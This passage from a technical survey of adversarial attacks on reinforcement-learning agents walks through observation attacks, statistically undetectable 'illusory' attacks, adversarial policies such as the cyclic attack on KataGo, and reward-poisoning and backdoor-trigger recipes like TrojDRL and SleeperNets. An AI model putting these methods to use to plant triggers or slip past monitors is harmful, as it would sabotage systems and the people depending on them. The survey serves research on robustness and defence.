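Despite this result, designers who know how often the agent will start in each room can still look for the policy with the highest average return. Memory can also help, because once the adversary is fixed, the victim faces an ordinary problem with unreliable observations, in which past observations carry information about the true state. In the grid with traps, Zhang and colleagues found a policy with eight internal memory states that almost cancelled the adversary's effect. However, that adversary had been optimised against the old policy, and an adversary optimised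 against the new one might do better.

The 2020 paper also bounds how much a stationary policy can lose. If no permitted observation changes the policy's action probabilities by more than $D$ (their total variation distance), the loss of value is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max|R| \cdot D$$

For this reason, several defences penalise such changes during training. But the bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802, while the policy can lose at most 100. The bound is therefore informative only when $D$ is below about 0.5 per cent.

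### Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD

When the observations are images or long lists of sensor readings, one can't solve the equation for the strongest adversary exactly. Three well-known attacks approximate the solution in different ways.

Robust SARSA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns how good each of the victim's actions is and then looks for an observation that triggers a bad one. The attacker first records the victim playing undisturbed and trains its own network $Q$ on the recorded steps $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_i', a_i')$, where $a_i'$ is the action the victim took next. It minimises

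$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \text{ near } a_i} \left[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2$$

The first sum trains $Q$ much as in DQN, but uses the victim's actual next action instead of the best one, as in SARSA. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises a $Q$ that changes sharply when the action changes slightly, because its gradients would mislead the attacker. During the attack, the attacker takes several gradient steps to find the $\hat s$ in $B(s)$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$. Here $Q$ is evaluated at the true state $s$ because the victim carries out its action there, even though it chose that action from the false state $\hat s$.

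Earlier attacks on PPO policies had no Q-function to use, because PPO learns only the state value $V$. They instead searched for an observation $\hat s$ with a low $V(\hat s)$. Such an observation looks like a bad state, but the action the victim takes in response may still be good in its true state. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, this attack reduced the return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while Robust SARSA reduced it to 914.

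The smoothness penalty usually strengthens the attack as well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack reduced the return to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. But on Humanoid, which has far more joints, the attack was stronger without the penalty, reducing the return to 716 rather than 1,036.

Robust SARSA learns its Q-function from undisturbed play, so its value estimates still leave out any interference after the current step. At the junction it would rate turning left at 1 and waiting at 0, so it would make the robot wait, for a loss of only 1.

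SA-RL, from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, removes this assumption by training the adversary as a policy in its own right. (Sun and colleagues gave it the name.) Its training loop is short:

1. The adversary's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The program clips $s + \Delta$ to keep it inside $B(s)$ and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state.
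4. The program records $-r$ as the adversary's reward and, after a batch of steps, updates the adversary with PPO.

This is a black-box attack because the adversary does not need the victim's weights or gradients. It does need the true states, the victim's rewards and very many practice runs against the victim, which someone with a copy of the policy could get in a simulator. The larger difficulty is the size of the output, because to attack the Pong player the network would have to learn by trial and error which of 28,224 brightness values to change, and how.

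PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which Sun and colleagues proposed, divides this work in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, reads the true state and decides only what the victim should do. An "actor", which needs no training, then uses the victim's gradients to search for a perturbation that makes the victim do it. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the director names a target action $\hat a$ and the actor looks for

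$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left[\pi(\hat a\,|\,\hat s) - \max_{a \neq \hat a} \pi(a\,|\,\hat s)\right]$$

It tries to maximise the target action's margin over the closest alternative within the budget. In Pong, the director chooses among only six actions. At the junction, the director could learn to choose "left", and then "ahead" on the walkway.

When the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as it can. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest adversary always makes the largest possible shift, so the director can ignore smaller shifts without ruling out the strongest attack. For robots with continuous movements, the director outputs a target movement and the actor brings the victim's output as close to it as possible. In every version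 the actor needs the victim's weights, so PA-AD is a white-box attack.

### How strong the learned attacks are

Sun and colleagues compared all three attacks on PPO policies for robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forward. Each observation is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The $L_\infty$ budget was between 0.05 and 0.15 in normalised units. Each entry in the table is the average return over 50 episodes.

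| Task | Numbers observed | No attack | Random noise | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Planning lets SA-RL push returns below zero. Zhang and colleagues observed that Robust SARSA typically made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop, while SA-RL made them move in the opposite direction.

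SA-RL and PA-AD are both proven to yield the strongest adversary if their training problem is solved perfectly. The table shows that training does not reach that solution, since SA-RL found a stronger adversary than PA-AD on HalfCheetah and a weaker one on the other three tasks. The lowest number in each row is therefore still only an upper bound on the worst-case return. SA-RL falls furthest behind on Ant, the task with the longest observation, as expected given that its output grows with the length of the observation.

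The difference is much greater on Atari games. Here the victims are DQN policies, each result is an average over 1,000 episodes, and "one-step attack" means Huang and colleagues' method of making the victim's top-ranked action less likely. Sun and colleagues left out Robust SARSA, which works only with continuous actions.

| Game | Budget ($L_\infty$) | No attack | One-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
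|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL did no more damage than random noise in Freeway, and only slightly more in the other four games. Sun and colleagues trained it for the same number of steps as PA-AD, so this is evidence that it learns slowly from images. It might have succeeded with far more training.

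PA-AD's advantage over attacks that don't plan varies a lot between games. In RoadRunner, the agent lost most of its points under those attacks and all of them under PA-AD. In Seaquest, a version of the one-step attack with a better optimiser reduced the agent's score to 2,337, almost as low as PA-AD's 2,304.

These budgets are also so small that the perturbations would be lost in an 8-bit image. With a budget of one full grey level, Zhang and colleagues found that a ten-step gradient attack with no planning already reduced an ordinary DQN policy's score to −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. When the budget is large enough for a simple attack to reach the minimum score, a planning adversary cannot lower an undefended policy's score any further.

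### Attacks on actions and on dynamics

An adversary can also leave the observations alone and alter what the victim does. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, write the action that reaches the environment as

$$\tilde a_t = a_t + p_t, \qquad \lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $a_t$ is the victim's choice and $p_t$ the perturbation. They trained such an adversary in the same way as SA-RL, with the victim's reward reversed. It has an easier job than an adversary that alters observations, because it can choose any action within the budget directly. An observation adversary can reach only the actions that some permitted observation would trigger. In a related model, a random action replaces the victim's choice with a fixed probability, which makes it a test against faults more than against an attacker.

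Attacks on the dynamics change how the environment responds. In a robust Markov decision process, the victim sees the true state, but the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set $U(s,a)$:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \min_{p \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The set might cover a range of masses, lengths or friction coefficients. The formula lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, so a floor could be slippery under one footstep and rough under the next. Some researchers therefore link the choices, which rules out many implausible combinations and makes the resulting policies less cautious.

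### Perturbations that change only gradually

Ordinary attacks on observations are equally erratic. An adversary with a budget of $\epsilon$ may push a sensor reading up by $\epsilon$ at one step and down by $\epsilon$ at the next. Liang and colleagues compare this to a wind that blows hard from one direction and then, a moment later, from the opposite one. Real disturbances tend to persist, and a policy that prepares for impossible ones may become needlessly cautious. They therefore define a temporally coupled attack by adding a limit on how fast the perturbation $p_t$ may change:

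$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/5$. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the perturbation can change by at most 0.03 per step, so the adversary needs at least ten steps to go from 0.15 to −0.15. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the extra limit has no effect.

Every temporally coupled attack is also a permitted ordinary attack, so the strongest coupled adversary can't do more harm than the strongest ordinary one. But in practice, coupled attacks sometimes do more harm. Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO, a method for hardening policies against worst-case ordinary attacks. Its simulated robot kept its balance fairly well under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. The coupled attack on this policy was highly effective at $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$ and became weaker as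 they relaxed the limit.

That pattern can occur only if the less restricted attackers missed attacks that were open to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps training by narrowing the search, and that a steady push in one direction is harder to resist than alternating pushes. A hardened policy may therefore test well against an ordinary learned attacker because the attacker searched poorly.

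Liang and colleagues' defence trains a growing set of victims and coupled adversaries against each other. Under coupled attacks on observations, its average return was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier method. On Humanoid, it outperformed policies hardened against action attacks, by 17 per cent under ordinary action attacks and by 40 per cent under coupled ones. These comparisons were made in simulation, and Liang and colleagues did not measure how quickly disturbances change on real machines. Some real faults, such as a sensor that briefly drops out, are abrupt and would exceed the new limit.

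Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, applied the idea to constrained tasks, in which a policy must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In their simulations, a ball or a car has to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries, and it incurs cost when it strays. Their limit on change also loosens over time:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert$$

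This makes the attack less gradual than its name suggests. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 and the adversary always perturbed at full strength, the limit would exceed $2\epsilon$ within about 20 steps, after which the attack would be an ordinary one.

Xu and colleagues tested a policy hardened against an ordinary attack designed to maximise cost. The table compares the policy's average cost under that attack and under their coupled attack.

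| Task | Cost under the attack it trained against | Cost under the coupled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 8.58 | 25.32 |
| Ball, running | 4.58 | 29.32 |
| Car, circling | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Car, running | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The hardened policy did much worse in both ball tasks and about the same in both car tasks. Coupling may not explain the difference, because the two attackers also have different goals (the coupled one tries to reduce reward as well as raise cost) and the policy had trained against only one of them. A fair test would run the coupled attacker with and without its limit on change, as Liang and colleagues did. Against an unhardened policy in the car-circling task, the coupled attack was much weaker, with a cost of 2.72 compared with 25.58 for the other attack.

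### Attacks that the victim cannot detect

A monitoring program can still detect a gradual perturbation. If an adversary slowly shifts the ball's apparent position in Pong until it is well away from the true one, a program that models the ball's normal motion could detect that it bounces off empty space. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) argues that most attacks on observations have this weakness, because the altered observations don't follow from one another as they would in the real environment. To avoid countermeasures, an adversary needs to keep the whole sequence plausible.

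Their strictest version, the perfect illusory attack, requires the victim's observations and actions to have exactly the same probability distribution as they would without an attack. No statistical test on those observations and actions could then reveal the adversary, however much data the victim collected.

Such an attack may involve a large perturbation. For example, a robot might deliver parcels by following an arrow at a building's entrance, which points left half the time and right half the time. An adversary that always reverses the arrow sends every parcel to the wrong place. If the two corridors look alike and the robot gets no feedback on its deliveries, it can't detect the attack, because it still sees each arrow half the time and turns the way it points. A limit on pixel changes might nevertheless forbid this attack.

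The deception works because the arrow's direction is random. If the arrow always pointed left and nothing else in the task or the policy were random, there would be only one normal record. To reproduce it, the adversary would have to show the robot what it usually sees, so the robot would take its usual actions and earn its usual return. A perfectly undetectable attack on observations could therefore do no harm in such a task.

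## Attacks through an opponent's behaviour

Even an attack that leaves no statistical trace requires the adversary to overwrite what the victim sees, which few people can do outside a simulator. In one example from Gleave and colleagues, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving around in front of it, not by adding noise to chosen pixels or making a building disappear. In another, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's market feed but can't edit anyone else's orders.

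They therefore asked whether an attacker, which they call an adversarial policy, could do serious damage using only its own legal moves. If such an attack works, the objection about access is much weaker, because anyone who shares an environment with the victim can already influence what it observes.

### Fixing the victim

As in the SA-MDP, fixing the victim's policy turns the attack into a one-player decision problem. The difference is that the adversary now chooses a move in the game, and the victim sees the true result of that move. Write $T(s'\,|\,s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$ for the probability of reaching state $s'$ from $s$ when the adversary $\alpha$ takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim $\nu$ takes action $a_\nu$. With the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

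$$T_\alpha(s'\,|\,s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu\,|\,s)\; T(s'\,|\,s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

The adversary doesn't know the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, so it learns by practising against the victim, as in SA-RL. This requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, which Gleave and colleagues think is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

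They also restrict themselves to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal player is guaranteed a minimum result against any opponent. A victim that falls below this minimum therefore has a real weakness, and the adversary's success gives a lower bound on how exploitable it is. In driving, by contrast, even an ideal policy may be exploitable. For example, a careful car would be right to wait for a pedestrian who keeps stepping into the road, even though the pedestrian could hold it up indefinitely.

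### Humanoids that win lying down

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of the players in training. The robots had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each robot observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many as its victim, and rewarded it only for winning. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

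In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up.

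Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these victims, using one opponent that moved at random and another that went limp. Each won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. In the penalty shoot-out they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent, so an opponent's strangeness alone may explain much of the damage there.

The most informative test blinded the runner to its opponent. It replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's observation with fixed values from a typical starting pose and left everything else the same.

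| Runner | Games won by ordinary blocker | Games won by adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded to the blocker | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost unbeatable for the adversary. Blinding would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, so it must have been winning through what the runner saw. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could always ignore the extra information.

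The network's internal activity fits this explanation. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the runner's activations when it played against an ordinary opponent. Under this model, the adversary produced the least likely activations of all, slightly less likely than those produced by random movement.

Adversaries did worse when the rules restricted them. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

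Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The adversary's joints supply 24 of these numbers in sumo between humanoids but only 15 in sumo between four-legged "ants", where the adversary's win rate was much lower. This is weak evidence for their suspicion, because a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over.

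The last row of the table shows a partial defence. Training the runner further against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play ordinary opponents. Mixing both kinds of opponent reduced this loss. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, these won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner up, so although the retraining may have fixed the original confusion, it left the runner vulnerable to a different attack.

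### Capturing a ring of stones

These humanoids were not especially good at their games, so a more capable policy might be harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group, and removes it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. A group is usually safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

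KataGo's network takes a board position and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions that follow. Each "visit" is roughly one step of this search. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

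Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that took little compute to train and that would lose to players KataGo can beat, since a version of KataGo trained for longer could beat the original without revealing any particular weakness. They started with a random network and trained it in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from the adversary's moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game, they matched it first with early versions of KataGo, then with stronger versions and more search.

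The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found something more serious. Its strategy goes roughly as follows:

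1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won by 106.5 to 137.5 points against the patched KataGo playing without search.

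This cyclic attack also worked without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move on high-end consumer hardware. Search clearly helps KataGo, but the last two rows are too uncertain to compare closely because each covers only 50 games, which gives margins of error of about 11 and 12 percentage points.

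The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This would be impossible if players could be ranked so that the higher-ranked player always won. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary exploits a specific flaw in KataGo.

### What the attacker needed

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients through it. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much. In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper and colleagues (2022) gave adversaries more access by letting them observe the victim's internal state at every step. These adversaries did better than black-box ones.

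Discovering the cyclic attack took a lot of computing by a hobbyist's standards. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor). Wang and colleagues put this at 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, though a later estimate of KataGo's total lowers the share to 10 per cent. The attack on passing took only 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 per cent.

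The attack is much easier to copy than to find. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

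Without further training, the trained adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Human players adapted more easily and have used the attack against both programs, as well as against FineArt and Sai. The flaw is therefore common to many Go programs, though an attack on one needs some adjustment to work reliably against another.

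### Three defences, three new attacks

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

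In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others, training new attackers against each finished defence. This matters because a defence that defeats every recorded attack can still fail against one that adapts to it.

KataGo's developers first defended it by training it on positions from known attacks, which by then had grown to a few tenths of a per cent of its training games. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate to 92 per cent, with 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence.

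For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest in self-play, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final network usually beat all the attackers it had faced in training when it used at least 16 visits.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers for information to cross the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

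All three defences failed:

| Defended network | Its visits per move | Attack | Games won by attacker | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new attacker | 81% | 5% |
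| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, final attacker of the series | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks that beat the December 2023 network, yet a new cyclic attacker did better against it. The nine rounds gave some protection, since the new attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games once the victim used 4,096 visits. But they also made the network weaker, and the original, undefended KataGo beat the final network in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

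The compute figures make the attacks look less compute-intensive than they were. The 8 per cent seems to compare about 1,450 GPU-days of further training for the attacker with the roughly 18,400 that KataGo's whole training run had used since it began to include cyclic positions. Most of that run was ordinary self-play. If only a few tenths of a per cent of it went on cyclic positions, the defence used less than about 100 GPU-days, and the attacker used many times more. The transformer's attacker had used more than four times its victim's compute in total, although most of this went into the original adversary it started from.

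Even so, these networks fail a simpler test. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. The defended programs are far stronger players than amateurs, but they still lose their rings to cyclic attacks, which amateurs can stop by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

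### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become stronger since these tests, but there is little sign that anyone has removed the flaw. Its news page announced two strong new networks in March and April 2026 without mentioning cyclic groups. The release notes for May, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list no fix for cyclic groups, though the release adds experimental support for training transformers.

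By August 2026, the KataGo project had released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It gives no results against cyclic attacks. The earlier vision transformer lost to such attacks, but it had far less training than KataGo's main networks, so its failure doesn't show how the new ones would do.

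In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But some unusual combinations still defeat it, and Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved.

Human players still describe the weakness as current. In a livestream reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that a player could beat the strongest programs by pretending to be stupid, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. His description closely matches the 2023 attack. The article doesn't identify any games or program version, so it is poor evidence about the newest networks.

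Beating KataGo by playing well is harder than beating it with the cyclic attack. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the leading Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by four and a half points in the second game of a match in July 2026. Shin had a head start of two stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. With the cyclic attack, a much weaker player had given KataGo nine stones and won.

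### Unexplored regions or a few blind spots

One explanation for these failures is that self-play leaves large parts of the game unexplored. A program that plays only itself learns about the positions its own style produces. It rarely builds rings, so it gets little training in judging them.

Wu's account of the error supports this. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false and gives no lasting protection. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, because stones that look disconnected locally may be connected around the loop. Wu thinks the network extends patterns from ordinary groups to rings, where they give the wrong answer. People also find these shapes confusing at first, but usually understand them after a short explanation.

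But the weakness may not require self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million human games, with no self-play. They measured a 70 per cent "attack probability" for this network on 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, and 24 per cent for a version with transformer layers mixed in. These small networks are much weaker than KataGo, so they may have failed for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that the deeper problem is a shortage of rings in the training data, whether the games come from people or from self-play. The transformer version's lower score doesn't prove that it is robust, because the recorded adversary could not adapt to it.

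The rival explanation is that the program has a few specific weaknesses, which it could learn to avoid. Most of the successful attacks look like variations on one idea. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether a ring was complete. Large differences appeared in only a few channels of one layer, and training against the attack changed those same channels. Such a small, localised error should be easier to fix than a general lack of knowledge.

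However, the attacks are similar partly because of how researchers trained them. Several of the attackers in the table started from one that already used the cyclic attack, and training does little to push an attacker towards a second weakness once it can exploit one. Two others are more informative because they started from an early version that did not yet use the cyclic attack. One rediscovered it against the network that had been through nine rounds of defence, and the other found the "gift" attack.

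In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule, so it had not learned that the rule mattered there. The developer describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which explains why extra search fixes it more easily than the cyclic flaw.

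The second explanation therefore fits the gift attack well but the cyclic attacks badly. The same comment lists some of the ways rings can differ: their size, the size and type of their eyes, the state of the group inside, and how many empty points each group has left. Each combination can change who wins the fight. The network doesn't generalize enough from ordinary fights, so it has to learn many of these combinations separately, across a very large region of the game that a person would call one blind spot.

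This would explain why every defence stopped the attacks it had trained on but remained vulnerable to others. It also suggests that adding examples by hand will continue to reduce the number of errors without eliminating them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attackers, but in their nine rounds, finding attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

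## Hidden triggers and false rewards planted during training

Wang and colleagues had to search for KataGo's weakness because their adversary could only play against a finished network. An adversary with access to the training process can plant a weakness instead.

### Making the wrong policy look best

A learner settles on whichever policy appears to earn the most, so false rewards can lead it to a policy of the adversary's choosing. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, express this as a constraint. The adversary picks a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ and replaces the true reward function $R$ with a false one, $\hat R$, for which

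$$\rho(\pi_\dagger, \hat R) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi, \hat R) + m \qquad \text{for every other policy } \pi$$

Here $\rho$ is the average reward per step and $m$ is a safety margin. The adversary uses the reward function closest to $R$ that satisfies the constraint, to make detection less likely.

Suppose a robot fetches parcels and chooses between two corridors on each trip. The short corridor earns a reward of 1 per trip and the long one earns 0.6. To make the long corridor look better by 0.1, the adversary has to shift the difference between them by 0.5. It could change each reward by 0.25, lowering the short corridor's to 0.75 and raising the long one's to 0.85.

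An adversary that can falsify only a few rewards must change each one by more. If it leaves the long corridor's reward at 0.6, it must lower the short corridor's average from 1 to 0.5. It can do this by giving a reward of −9 on 5 per cent of the short trips, since $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-9) = 0.5$. But if false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary has to change the reward to 0 on half of the short trips.

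Larger problems have far too many policies to compare one by one. With 10 junctions and 4 choices at each, there are 1,048,575 policies besides the target. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the adversary need only compare the target with the 30 policies that differ from it at a single junction. They also prove that an adversary can always make any policy look best by planting false rewards, a guarantee that does not extend to attacks that change the dynamics.

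The guarantee does not limit how much the adversary must change the rewards. If the short corridor earned 100 per trip, the adversary would have to shift the difference by about 100. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the exact conditions under which an adversary can succeed with limited changes to the rewards in linear MDPs, a class of simplified environments. They find that some tasks resist attacks that make only small changes, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defence.

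### A policy with two behaviours

The robot's owner would probably notice that it always takes the long corridor. A backdoor is harder to notice because the policy behaves normally unless its observation contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner of the image. The trigger makes the policy take a target action, whatever the consequences.

Researchers report the attack success rate, or how often the policy takes the target action when the trigger is present, and the clean return, which should match that of an unpoisoned policy. An attack with a high success rate may still do little harm. In the game Breakout, for instance, a common target action is to stand still, which often doesn't hurt the player.

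Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, demonstrated the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, on six Atari games. During training, their adversary did the following at regular intervals:

1. It stamped a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the newest frame.
2. In the stronger version of the attack, it forced the target action on half of the stamped frames and some other action on the rest. In the weaker version, it left the learner's actions alone.
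3. It set the reward to 1 if the action was the target and to −1 if it was not.

The penalty for other actions matters as much as the bonus for the target action. If every action on a stamped frame earned a reward of 1, the learner would assign them all the same high value, and training would not favor the target action.

The adversary stamped a patch on 20,000 of 80 million frames, or 0.025 per cent. The trained policies took the target action on 99 to 100 per cent of stamped frames and scored normally on clean ones. When the patch stayed on the screen, the backdoored Breakout policy lost a life after 24 frames on average, or 26 with the weaker attack. An ordinary policy lasted 723 frames with the same patch, so the patch itself was harmless.

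### Cancelling the future

A fixed bonus of 1 fails when the target action gives up enough future reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the target action ends the episode with nothing, and the alternative leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, worth 99 in total. TrojDRL's false rewards make the target action worth 1 and the alternative worth −1 + 99 = 98, so the learner will keep choosing the alternative.

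Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, solved this by making the false reward depend on what happens next. In its idealised form, the reward on a triggered step is

$$\hat r_t = \mathbb{1}[a_t = a^+] - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

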